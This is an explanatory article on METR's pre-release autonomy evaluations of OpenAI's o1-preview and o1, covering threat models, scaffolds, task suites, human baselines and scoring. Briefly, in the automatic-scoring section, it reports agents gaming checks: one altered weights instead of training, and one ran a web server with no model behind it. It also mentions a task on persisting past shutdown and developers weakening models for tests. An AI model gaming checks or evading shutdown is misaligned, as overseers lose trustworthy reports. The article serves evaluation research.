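# METR's pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI o1-preview and o1

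## Who tested the o1 models, and what they were looking for

OpenAI announced o1, a large language model, in September 2024. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI let METR, a research nonprofit, test both o1 and o1-preview, an early version that came out first, before the public could use them. METR wanted to find out how well the models could carry out long tasks on a computer without help. Testing a model before its release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and it happens while the company can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

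METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in two rounds before their release. In August and September 2024 it tested o1-preview and a faster model called o1-mini, and later, before December 2024, it tested an unfinished version of o1. OpenAI summarised the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside a model to report how it and others tested the model for safety.

In METR's standard setup, o1-preview did worse than models already on the market. OpenAI (2024) reported in the September card that when METR adapted the setup to o1-preview, the model did about as well as the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The early o1 did better. OpenAI (2024) reported in the December card that, with an adapted setup, it roughly matched people who had two hours for each task. Both times, METR warned that the models could probably do more than its scores showed.

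Drawing on METR's November update, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models of 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These models are far more capable than o1-preview and o1, so the 2024 evaluations are now of interest mainly for how METR did the testing.

### METR and the worry about autonomy

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its co-founder Beth Barnes had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In mid-2024, Barnes told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the goal was for the world not to "be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". By then METR had already done a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-4.

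METR is funded by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. This limits its financial dependence on the companies, but METR, like any outside evaluator, still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

In 2024, METR was concerned about the danger of AI autonomy. Its example protocol for this kind of testing (METR, 2024) described the target as AI systems that can complete seriously harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. Such a system might still hire or manipulate people.

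A large model that spreads by copying itself onto new machines would have to find specialised chips to run on, pay for them and keep them working, perhaps while a government tried to stop it. This would involve ordinary activities such as making money and renting computers, which is partly why METR wanted to test for ordinary-looking skills. Cyberattacks are more obviously dangerous. The hardest example in METR's protocol is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm (a program that spreads by itself) to exploit it, and turn the infected machines into a botnet under one controller. METR estimated this would take a person 64 to 256 hours.

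A model could cause these harms without turning against its makers, because a thief could steal its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) and instruct it to do the harm. METR therefore measured what models could do and mostly set aside what they might "want". Barnes told Filan that the models of the day were safe because they couldn't do anything very bad even if they tried their hardest. As long as that holds, nobody needs to settle whether a model has bad intentions. But the argument depends on measuring ability accurately, and it fails if a model looks weak only because the tester handled it badly.

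By mid-2024 METR was thinking most about a different concern, AI systems that speed up AI research. Barnes argued that once models can do a large share of this research, any other danger on the list might arrive very soon afterwards, and that anyone who stole such a model could use it to catch up. Barnes thought it a "type error" to call faster research a threat, since it harms nobody directly, and preferred to treat it as a way of judging how much warning time remains. Others at METR saw it slightly differently, but in practice both views lead to the same tests.

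A chatbot could do great harm without being able to finish long tasks unaided, for example by talking someone through engineering a pathogen or producing convincing fake videos. METR wrote that its protocol would not catch such risks and that others should test for them separately.

METR designed its tests by starting with a story of how something very bad might happen. It listed the activities a model would have to carry out along the way, then looked for tasks that involve similar activities but that a tester can run legally, safely and many times over. *METR Updates & Research Directions* (Barnes, 2024), published between the two o1 evaluations, explained that METR hoped to end up with a number that rises as models become more dangerous, and whose current level people can use to judge whether they need to take precautions.

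### Reasoning models and the o1 family

Reasoning models made that number harder to guess from other evidence. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, generally starts on its answer straight away. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem first, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and switch approach when the first one wasn't working. Users see only a summary of o1's chain of thought.

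OpenAI also found that o1 improved steadily with more computing power during training, and improved further with more time to think about each question. The second finding complicates testing, because the same model can look stronger or weaker depending on how long the tester lets it run.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It described o1-mini, another model in the same family, as faster and particularly good at coding. The full o1 followed in December, with a system card dated 5 December. METR's second evaluation used an earlier checkpoint of o1, a copy of the model saved during training that may differ from the released version.

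Checkpoints of the same model can perform very differently. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school-level puzzles, while the final version solved 43.0%. Results from an earlier checkpoint are therefore only indirect evidence about the released model.

On exams the new models were a big step up. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview in the 62nd and o1 in the 89th. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1-preview answered 44.6% of the questions correctly on a single try and o1 answered 74.4%. (For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave 12% in its text and 9.3% in its table. Either way the gap is enormous.)

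A jump like that may not carry over to long tasks. Someone who does brilliantly in a medical exam will probably make a decent doctor, because people who know that much medicine tend to have the other skills too. Barnes pointed out to Filan that exams predict much less about models, whose strengths and weaknesses fall in different places. METR's results support this to some degree, since o1-preview struggled to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a public model that was not a reasoning model, on METR's tasks.

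OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, so other researchers can't simply rerun the tests.

### Turning a model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it outputs and feeds the results back to it. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

Suppose the task is to repair a website that has stopped loading. The scaffold gives the model the task and tells it how to issue commands in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The model writes a command to display the web server's error log. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The log shows that another program is using the server's port (its channel to the network). The model writes a second command to identify that program,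 a third to stop it and a fourth to restart the server. A careful agent then loads the page to check that it works before reporting that the job is finished.

A model can fail at this for reasons that have little to do with knowing about web servers. It might write its command in a format that the scaffold can't read, describe the repair to an imaginary user instead of making it, or forget the log's contents before it needs them. In its testing guidelines, METR (2024) said a scaffold should at least provide room to reason in writing, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to handle tasks that grow too long for the model to take in all at once. METR used a simple standard program, its baseline scaffold, for every model. For o1-preview and o1, it also used an adapted scaffold, which it had changed to suit the model under test.

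Adapting a scaffold is one form of elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. Testers can also change the prompts, allow more computing time, or fine-tune the model with a little extra training. METR considers the bare model the wrong thing to measure because other people can improve its performance later. Thieves can retrain a model they have stolen, and so can the company's own staff. Once a model is on sale, huge numbers of users will also look for ways to get more out of it. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to get away with tweaking a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test while keeping nearly all of its ability, a possibility METR raised.

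Filan raised a remaining difficulty with Barnes. If a tester keeps trying prompts until one makes the model succeed, the success may reflect the tester's skill rather than the model's. Barnes replied that a tester should do all the tinkering on one set of tasks and take the score from another. It is fair to count a prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks, because anyone could use it all the time, but a hint that helps with only one task deserves less credit.

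METR's earlier tests of GPT-4 were messier. GPT-4 was bad at using web browsers and METR couldn't fine-tune it, so a staff member acted as the browser, describing pages and carrying out the model's clicks. Barnes conceded that this was not very rigorous, but it let METR see whether the model would fail at the next step anyway, which it usually did.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If the agent in the example repairs the website, the tester has a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model can do at least that much. A failure is much harder to interpret, since the task may have been beyond the model or the scaffold may have gotten in its way. An upper bound is a level of ability that people can trust the model not to exceed. Failed attempts don't establish one, however many there are, unless there is good reason to think that nobody else could have gotten the model to succeed.

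Testing mostly establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, although safety decisions mostly require an upper bound. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in its own tests of o1, warning that more prompting, more fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers had seen.

Barnes told Filan that there was no good evidence for upper bounds, and described what would count as some. Evaluators would choose a skill that a dangerous task clearly requires, such as noticing that a plan has hit a dead end, and train the model on plenty of examples. If the model still couldn't learn the skill, that would be reassuring. But given enough examples, models usually learned to do about as well as people.

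METR's experience with GPT-4 was somewhat reassuring. When METR tested that model, it forecast how quickly the public would get more out of it than METR's own staff had, and the improvements after release were at the low end of its forecast. They came from steady further training by OpenAI, and nobody found a single trick that transformed the model. But GPT-4 was an older kind of model, and it's unclear how much this experience should have reassured METR about o1.

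The difference between the two bounds matters when people use a score to make decisions. In March 2024 METR offered only one cut-off, a task length of one hour, which it called very conservative. If a model could only manage tasks shorter than that, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing it, or even scaling it up fourfold, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That judgement assumed that the tester had followed the whole protocol, including elicitation. If a model scored 40 minutes in a scaffold it couldn't operate properly, nobody could tell whether its real ability was above or below the cut-off.

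## How METR's tasks and human comparison worked

METR's tests give an agent a goal and a virtual environment, an isolated computer holding the files the task needs. The agent has limits on elapsed time and on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit, and then a program scores the attempt between 0 and 1.

METR evaluated o1-preview on 77 tasks. Its 2024 report on GPT-4o describes a suite of the same size, grouped into 30 families of similar tasks, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists 86 tasks in 31 families for that evaluation. The tasks cover software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, research and reasoning. According to its *Resources* web page, METR wrote most of its tasks from scratch so that models wouldn't have memorised the solutions.

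### What the agents had to do

The easiest tasks take a person a minute or two and the hardest take several working days. METR sorted them into six groups by human working time. The table gives one family for each group, with the average time for the family. (Tasks in the same family can differ in length, so they don't always fall in the same group.)

| Group | Example family | What the agent has to do | Average human time |
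|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | wikipedia_research | Answer a simple question using Wikipedia | 1 min |
| 4–15 minutes | make_web_server | Write a simple web server | 6 min |
| 15–60 minutes | munge_data | Infer from examples how to convert data from one layout to another, and write a script that does it | 30 min |
| 1–4 hours | env_scientist | Discover the hidden rules of a small artificial world | 1 h 10 min |
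| 4–16 hours | cuda_backtesting | Speed up a program by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics chip | 12 h 49 min |
| 16–64 hours | data_deduplication | Remove near-duplicates from a collection of texts efficiently | 23 h 12 min |

In the env_scientist tasks, the world is a grid of ones and zeros that changes over time according to fixed rules, which the agent has to find by experiment. For example, it might suspect that a cell's next value depends on the cells beside it, so it could set up two grids that differ in a single cell and compare how they change. It can also check whether its theory is right. The aim is to use as few experiments and checks as possible, so an agent that guesses at random does badly even if it eventually finds the rules. General knowledge is little help because METR made up the worlds.

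The password_check family is closer to ordinary hacking. The agent gets a program that accepts only one password, without the source code or the usual tools for taking programs apart. METR published part of a successful attempt by GPT-4o. The agent converted the program back into low-level instructions and noticed a function that scrambles and unscrambles text. It found where the file stored the scrambled password and copied out the bytes. It then reversed the scrambling, which combined each byte with its position in the sequence, and got the word "persimmoniously", which the program accepted.

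Some tasks are pass or fail, and others give partial credit. In the blackbox family, the agent works out a hidden function by feeding it inputs, and a correct answer earns full marks only if the agent used the fewest possible queries. The avoid_shutdown family is more obviously related to the worry about autonomy. The agent must make sure a file receives a certain value after the agent's own process has stopped, while a hostile program tries to prevent it.

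### Timing people on the same tasks

A score such as 0.4 doesn't mean much to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks, so METR also paid people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt them. For the GPT-4o report, most of the timings came from contractors working in the same environments as the agents. Nearly all had a STEM degree and some technical work experience, and more than half had at least three years of that experience. METR paid them by the hour and told them to complete the task and record how long it took. No task had more than two human attempts. For the few tasks with none, METR estimated the time from the steps involved.

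METR gave more detail a few months later in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), when it tested DeepSeek-V3 on 76 of the 77 o1-preview tasks. It dropped the other task because of a scoring error. Most baseliners first had to pass a moderately hard test in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity, and could then attempt only tasks in that field or tasks that needed no special expertise. They could browse the web to fill gaps in their knowledge, but they couldn't use language models or download files into the test machine. An attempt counted as successful if it scored at least 0.8.

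Twelve of the 76 tasks, nearly one in six, had no proper human baseline because they needed expertise that none of the baseliners had. For three of these, METR used times from less rigorous trial runs. For the other nine, its staff studied the task and estimated how long it would take.

### Turning scores into minutes

For the GPT-4o report, METR ran each agent on each task ten times. It threw out the runs that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, which were fewer than 3% of the total, and averaged the rest to get one score per task.

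METR weighted the 77 tasks to reduce the influence of the kinds of task it had most of. It first multiplied each task's weight by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks counted three times as much as a family of one, instead of nine times. It then adjusted the weights so that each of the six time groups contributed equally to the total. An agent's overall score is the weighted average, again between 0 and 1.

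Finally, METR estimated how well people would have scored with a given time limit on each task. It drew these human scores as horizontal lines across its charts of agent performance. An agent's human time equivalent is the time limit whose line matches the agent's score. Barnes (2024) writes in *METR Updates & Research Directions* that the lines are meant to let people make statements such as that models can now do the sort of task a human can accomplish in four hours.

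METR estimated the lines from its baseliners' results, without stopping anyone after 30 minutes. A simplified calculation shows roughly how this works. It assumes that a person finishes every task in exactly its listed time, and that each doubling of time between a group's shortest and longest tasks covers the same share of the group. With a 30-minute limit, this person completes everything in the first two groups and about half of the third. Each group is worth a sixth of the total, so the score is 2.5/6, or about 0.42. With a two-hour limit, the person also finishes the rest of the third group and half of the fourth, and scores 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

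On this idealised scale, a score of s corresponds to about 4^(6s) minutes. Quadrupling the time raises the score by only 1/6 of a point, so small errors in the score become large errors in the time. If an agent's true score is between 0.34 and 0.50, its human time equivalent is between about 17 minutes and a little over an hour.

METR found that GPT-4o did about as well as its baseliners would have done with 30 minutes per task, but warned that the error bars were large. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet and slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 30 minutes, so the human comparison was too coarse to separate two models with similar scores. The two-hour estimate for the early o1 is four times as long as GPT-4o's, but on the idealised scale this increase requires a gain of only about 17 percentage points.

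The 30-minute figure does not measure how long GPT-4o took. On almost every task it could do, the agent was much cheaper than a person, often by a factor of ten, but it gained less than people did from a larger budget. METR noted that this comparison is uneven because the agents had a fixed token limit, while the contractors worked until they were done.

GPT-4o could have failed some tasks shorter than 30 minutes and completed some longer ones and still received the 30-minute figure. METR's March 2024 protocol shows how agents' success rates at different task lengths are combined into a single number. It uses an older formula, which groups tasks into seven ranges of length, adds up an agent's success rates across them to get a level L, and converts this to 4^L minutes. One of METR's invented examples is an agent that succeeds at 94% of tasks lasting several minutes, 80% of those lasting up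 to an hour and half of those lasting a few hours, with its success rate dropping quickly after that. Its rates add up to 3.3, or 1.7 hours. Another agent completes only 70% of the tasks lasting several minutes and 60% of those lasting up to an hour, but still completes a fifth of those that take a person 64 hours or more. Its rates add up to 3.7, or 2.8 hours, so it gets the higher number even though it would be the worse choice for a half-hour job.

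METR later replaced the human time equivalent with the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the length of task a model completes 50% of the time.

### Few tasks and fewer timings

Seventy-seven tasks are few for such a wide range, and long tasks are especially scarce. Only two of the 30 families had an average human time above 16 hours. The longest group still carries a sixth of the total weight, so each task in it has a large effect on the overall score. If a group held four equally weighted tasks, solving one more would raise an agent's overall score by 1/24. On the idealised scale, that would raise a reading of 30 minutes to about 42 minutes.

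The human times are also uncertain. METR found that people took very different amounts of time on the same task, and at most two attempts per task are too few to average out those differences. One task family involves correcting a typo in the settings of a molecular simulation. METR listed this family at 4 minutes in the GPT-4o report, while Kwa and colleagues listed a task from it at 9 minutes.

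Another problem is that human time on very short tasks partly measures how fast people read, and models read far faster. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts from METR's later work. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

METR agreed that a larger, more varied task suite would be more informative. It had chosen these tasks partly because they were easy to work with.

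### Who the agents were compared with

The contractors weren't necessarily experts in the subject of each task, and METR acknowledged that they may have taken much longer than an expert would. Kwa and colleagues later timed outside contractors and METR staff on five real problems from a software project that the staff maintained. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. For example, the maintainers fixed one error in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix.

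The same experiment included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates were about what METR would have predicted from the contractors' times, but lower than it would have predicted from the maintainers' times. The comparison is therefore with a capable newcomer, and an employee who knows the system well could probably match GPT-4o in much less than 30 minutes. The difference should be smaller on METR's test tasks, which need less background knowledge than most real projects.

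Excluding failed human attempts distorts the measurement in the other direction. In the later data, about 460 baseliner attempts yielded only 286 usable successes, and Kwa and colleagues calculated task lengths from the successes alone. The task often proved hardest in the failed attempts, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are and models look weaker. This matters most for long tasks, where baseliners often failed more than half the time.

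Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because some people lacked the expertise for a task and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. By then METR was also paying bonuses for success and speed, which made it sensible for a contractor to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for one that would pay better. When Kwa and colleagues measured the baseliners in the same way as the models, the baseliners had a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although they were allowed up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this artificially low. Still, any claim that a model matches "a person with two hours" calls for caution, since so much depends on how the person is paid and whether they keep trying.

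### Automatic scoring

Scoring by computer is cheap and lets METR run the same task many times, but it restricts METR to tasks whose results a program can check. This leaves out most work that depends on judgement. An agent can also sometimes get a good score without doing the task.

OpenAI saw this in its own tests of GPT-4o. One task was to set up a language model on a rented computer so that others could send it requests over the web. In some runs GPT-4o passed the automatic check, but staff who reviewed its work found failures, such as a web server that accepted correctly formatted requests but had no language model behind it. Barnes described a case at METR in which an agent that had to train a model skipped the training and slightly altered the model's weights, which was enough to match the performance METR was looking for.

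To address this, METR has people read the transcripts. This catches the more blatant cases, but it takes a lot of work with hundreds of runs per agent. Reading transcripts also helps with the opposite error, where an agent fails because of a fixable obstacle that has little to do with its ability.

### The distance from real replication

The suite only indirectly measures a model's ability to replicate. METR conceded that its tasks aren't closely tied to particular dangers, and said they measure something more like the ability to do professional engineering and research independently.

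On METR's suite, GPT-4o's performance was comparable to that of a person given half an hour. On OpenAI's own replication tasks, which included setting up a language model on a rented computer, it scored 0% over 100 trials. It managed individual steps, such as creating login keys and connecting to remote machines, but it spent much of its time on simple mistakes and couldn't reliably combine the steps. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI used different tasks and a different setup, but they suggest that a model can have many of the necessary skills and still fail at the whole job.

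Real replication would also be hard in ways that METR's tasks mostly are not. Kwa and colleagues noted that METR's test environments change little unless the agent changes them, that one mistake is rarely fatal, and that hardly any tasks require the agent to conserve a limited resource. They rated their tasks for this sort of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, even when the tasks took people equally long.

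METR says it deliberately made the tasks easier than their real-world equivalents. A model that matches people on them isn't necessarily dangerous, but METR considers a model's failure to do so a good indication that it lacks dangerous autonomous abilities. This inference is reasonable as long as the tester has gotten close to the model's best performance.

In its March protocol, METR wrote that the hours a task takes a person are "not a great metric" of how difficult it is for a model, or of how dangerous the relevant abilities are. The measure is more dependable for comparing models, because tasks that are unusually easy for models raise every model's score. Kwa and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty in their later measurements was shared between models in this way. However, scores are easiest to compare when all the models run in the same scaffold, and METR eventually gave o1-preview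 a separate one.

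## How adapting the scaffold changed the results

METR first ran o1-preview and o1-mini in its standard scaffold. The kinds of mistakes the models made there help explain why adapting the scaffold raised their scores so much.

### Trouble with tools

Modular, METR's standard scaffold in this period, provides little more than a basic loop in which the model runs Python code or terminal commands one at a time and sees the output. The scaffold also shortens the history when it gets too long. The model must do everything else, including planning and noticing mistakes.

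o1-preview and o1-mini weren't good at this. OpenAI reported in the September card that both models seemed to struggle to use their tools and to respond properly to feedback from the environment. Yet METR thought they were better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans, giving advice and suggesting corrections.

A model can do any of those things in a single reply. Working as an agent takes a long series of replies, each of which should account for what the computer did in response to the last. For example, if a well-written script fails because the data is in a different folder, the model could get stuck by running the same script again or carrying on as though it had worked.

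OpenAI's training probably explains some of the trouble. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't trained o1-preview and o1-mini to use tools for running code or editing files. It made this remark about its own test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects, and didn't connect it with METR's results. But METR's agents do most of their work by running code, so the lack of training would have hurt them too.

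OpenAI also adapted its scaffolds to the new models to work around the problem in its own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it used Agentless, an open-source scaffold that takes a model through fixed stages instead of letting it choose its own actions, and gave each model five tries at producing a usable fix. For its replication tasks, it wrote a simple program for the o1 models that extracted Python commands from their answers and ran them.

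The early o1 may have had some practice with tools. OpenAI wrote in the December card that o1 "does not support code execution or file editing tools", but the same card mentions tool-use formats from the model's training that METR didn't know about. If the model had learned one format and METR's scaffold expected another, some of its mistakes came from that mismatch rather than from a lack of ability.

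METR wrote in its March 2024 guidelines that the model under test shouldn't be noticeably worse at basic agent skills than earlier generations of models. It should reliably follow instructions, use its tools in the correct format and make a reasonable attempt at the goal. The o1 models didn't meet these criteria in the standard scaffold, so METR had reason to distrust their first scores before it knew whether a better scaffold would help.

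### Letting the o1 models give advice

METR first adapted the scaffold to the models' strengths. It had o1-preview and o1-mini advise other models, and had the agent choose from several options at each step instead of carrying out the first one. OpenAI doesn't name the other models or give the number of options.

In the earlier example of the broken website, o1-preview could read the error log and advise finding out which program is using the server's port. A second model, more used to working in a terminal, would turn that advice into a correctly formatted command, so o1-preview would never have to operate the terminal itself. If the command failed, o1-preview would suggest a correction.

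With these changes, o1-preview went from scoring below the public models to about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, which METR ran in its standard scaffold. Agents that used o1-mini did about as well, but neither model beat Claude.

This took METR only a few days, and the idea wasn't unusual. In its March guidelines, METR had said it expected AI companies to have much better agents than its own simple ones, and it listed using more computing power to generate better actions as one feature of those agents. Anyone else who wanted to get more out of o1-preview could have tried the same thing.

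When o1-preview supplies the plan and another model turns it into commands, the score reflects what the two can do together. That is reasonable to measure when assessing how dangerous o1-preview could be, since a user with access to both models could combine them. But it's a poor guide to how good an agent o1-preview is by itself, because the second model may have made up for o1-preview's poor tool use or made its own mistakes in carrying out good advice.

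### How the agent chooses each action

By December, METR's adapted agent was choosing from six options at each step. This matches Triframe, the scaffold METR later used to measure o1's time horizon. According to *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview but measured that model's time horizon with a related scaffold, duet.

Triframe divides each step between an advisor, several actors and several raters. These are separate requests to a model, with different instructions. When METR measured o1's time horizon, o1 filled all the roles itself, and each step went like this:

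1. The advisor reads the task and everything that has happened so far, and suggests a plan for what to do next.
2. The actors propose six commands. Three of the proposals follow the advisor's plan and three ignore it.
3. The raters compare the proposals and give each one two scores between −2 and 2.
4. The scaffold averages the two scores, runs the command with the highest average and discards the other five. It adds the output to the history, and the next step begins.

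The table shows how one step might go for the broken website, after the agent has learned that another program is using the server's port. The advisor has suggested identifying that program before changing anything. The options and scores are invented.

| Option | Follows the plan? | Proposed action | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Show which program is using the port | 2, 2 | 2 |
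| 2 | Yes | List every running program | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | Show which program is using the port, but with a typing error in the command | −1, 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | No | Restart the web server straight away | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | No | Read the rest of the error log | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | No | Write instructions telling the user how to free the port | −2, −2 | −2 |

Mistakes like options 3 and 6 can make an agent fail in the standard scaffold, which runs whatever the model writes first. In Triframe they do no harm as long as the raters rate another option higher. Option 6 would have been useless because there is no user to read the instructions. Newer models still sometimes address a user who isn't there. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, the model often finished by offering to do more work if the user wanted it.

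METR wanted more varied options, so it included the three proposals that ignore the plan. These proposals also let the agent abandon a bad plan. In 2026, METR saw the danger of sticking to a plan when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. In one attempt, the model made a four-step plan and found only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach.

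The design also seems well suited to what METR had noticed about the o1 models in September. It's often easier to see that a command is wrong than to write the right one, and the models were already good at suggesting corrections. Triframe has the model check a command before the agent runs it. A model that responds badly to feedback may not recover from a mistake, so it has more to gain from avoiding one.

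### Why slightly better steps matter

A small improvement at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a whole task. For example, if an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt, it will complete the task 0.9^10 of the time, or about 35%. If choosing from several options raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will complete the task about 60% of the time.

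The benefit grows with the length of the task. Over fifty steps, the same improvement would raise the success rate roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.5% to about 8%. This is one reason a modest change to a scaffold might matter more in METR's tests than in an exam with separate questions.

Real agents can often fix their mistakes, and few of METR's tasks penalize a single error heavily. If the agent in the example repaired half of its wrong steps, it would complete 60% of the ten-step tasks without any extra options. Raising its success rate at each step, before repairs, from 90% to 95% would then increase that to about 78%, a smaller but still substantial gain. The first calculation better fits an agent that rarely recovers from its mistakes, and METR's description of the o1 models in the standard scaffold suggests that they rarely did.

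### When choosing doesn't help

More options help only if the rater can tell good ones from bad ones. In the simplest case, each step has two options, each of which is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right in 81% of steps and both are wrong in 1%, so the rater's choice matters only in the remaining 18%, where exactly one is right.

| How often the rater picks the right option when only one is right | Steps the agent gets right | Ten-step tasks it completes |
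|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 90% |
| 78% | 95% | 60% |
| 50% (guessing) | 90% | 35% |
| 25% | 85.5% | 21% |

A rater that guesses uses extra compute without improving the results, but one that tends to rate worse commands higher makes the agent perform worse than if it had run the first command. For example, the rater might give high ratings to commands that look impressive, or to submitting an answer that the agent should have checked first.

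The calculation also assumes that the options go wrong independently, which is optimistic when they all come from the same model. With six independent options that are each right 90% of the time, all six would be wrong only once in a million steps. But if the model has misunderstood how a tool works, it will probably make the same mistake in every proposal, and even a perfect rater would have no correct option to choose. The proposals that ignore the plan help with mistakes in the plan but not with gaps in the model's knowledge.

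These limits may explain why the same changes can help one model a lot and another hardly at all. The changes can help a lot if a model makes occasional slips and can recognise them. A model that rarely slips, or can't recognise its slips, has little to gain and may even do worse.

### The price of extra options

In the standard scaffold, the model writes one response for each action. In Triframe, it writes one plan, six proposals and at least two sets of ratings for each action, which makes at least nine responses if each set covers all six proposals. The model processes the history of the attempt for each response, and a reasoning model also produces a new chain of thought each time.

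Each step in Triframe takes nine times as many responses as in the standard scaffold, but might take only around three times as long. The agent has to wait for the plan, the proposals and the ratings in turn, but the model can write all six proposals at the same time, and then all the ratings. The extra tokens are harder to avoid. If all the responses were about the same length, a token budget that allowed 90 steps in the standard scaffold would allow only ten in Triframe. Unless the tester raises the budget, an agent can make better choices and still run out of tokens before it finishes.

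METR had found that GPT-4o was often about ten times cheaper than a person on tasks it could do. A ninefold increase in cost would use up nearly all of that saving. OpenAI's system cards don't give the cost of METR's adapted agents, so it's unclear whether they were cheaper than people, or by how much. The cost might not matter much to a thief or a government trying to do serious harm.

A bigger token budget isn't enough by itself to improve results. In its 2026 comparison, METR worried that Claude Opus 4.5 might need more than the 8 million tokens it had allowed in Claude Code. It tried again with 32 million and got almost the same preliminary result. Triframe, by contrast, uses the extra tokens to find and reject bad actions before they happen.

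### What the early o1 achieved

OpenAI reported that the early o1, like o1-preview, at first seemed to do worse than a public model when METR tested it in the standard scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold, the agent beat the best public model, which OpenAI identifies as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the standard scaffold. The agent's score was similar to that of people given two hours for each task.

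| Model | In METR's standard scaffold | In a scaffold adapted to o1-preview or o1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Below public models | About level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the standard scaffold |
| Early o1 | Apparently below a public model | Above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the standard scaffold, and similar to people with two hours per task |
| Other models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best | Smaller, mixed effects from the changes for o1-preview |

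Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the same name, and METR later labelled the two versions "Old" and "New". The September result must refer to the original, because it predates the upgrade. OpenAI doesn't specify the version in the December card, but the phrase "best public model" suggests the upgraded one. If so, the early o1 was compared with a stronger model than o1-preview was.

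METR had a better model to test in December than in September, but it had also had more time to learn how to run a reasoning model as an agent, so OpenAI shouldn't get credit for all of the improvement. To separate the two effects, METR would have had to run o1-preview in exactly the same scaffold as the early o1, and neither card reports such a test.

The results in the standard scaffold are more alike. In both evaluations, a new model that OpenAI presented as a big advance in reasoning scored below a publicly available model. The adapted results show that the advance did improve agents built on the early o1, but a tester who relied on the standard scaffold alone could easily have concluded that it did not.

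The early o1 also completed a task in the env_scientist family, where the agent works out the hidden rules of an artificial world by experiment. METR had never seen a public model succeed at this task. By December o1-preview was public, so it had presumably failed the task.

This success is a different kind of evidence from the overall score. The scaffold can catch a badly written command, but models generate and score the six options, so it can't supply an insight that none of them has. The model also couldn't have remembered the rules, because METR made them up. The success therefore points to an improvement in o1's reasoning, but it was on only one task, and OpenAI doesn't report how many times the model tried.

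The adapted scaffold may still have helped the agent avoid wasting experiments. An agent in Triframe can consider six experiments and run only one, whereas in the standard scaffold every badly chosen experiment is run and counted.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, without such a check, on a task with a limited number of queries. In several attempts, the model used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them. A good rater might have noticed the missing print command before the script ran.

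### Was the comparison with Claude fair?

In both rounds, OpenAI reported an adapted agent's score next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in the standard scaffold. The o1 models had extra options at each step, and METR staff worked to fix their particular weaknesses. Claude had neither advantage, so the comparison appears to favor the o1 models.

In September, METR tried the o1-preview changes on other models and found that they had "smaller, mixed effects". The changes evidently dealt with problems that were worse for o1-preview than for the other models. This result rules out the simplest objection, that any model would improve as much if it could choose from several options, in which case the comparison would mostly have measured which model had more computing power.

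But they were designed for o1-preview, so it's not surprising that they helped it most. To treat Claude equally, METR would have had to spend a similar amount of time studying Claude's failures and changing the scaffold to prevent them. The September check can't show how much that would have helped Claude.

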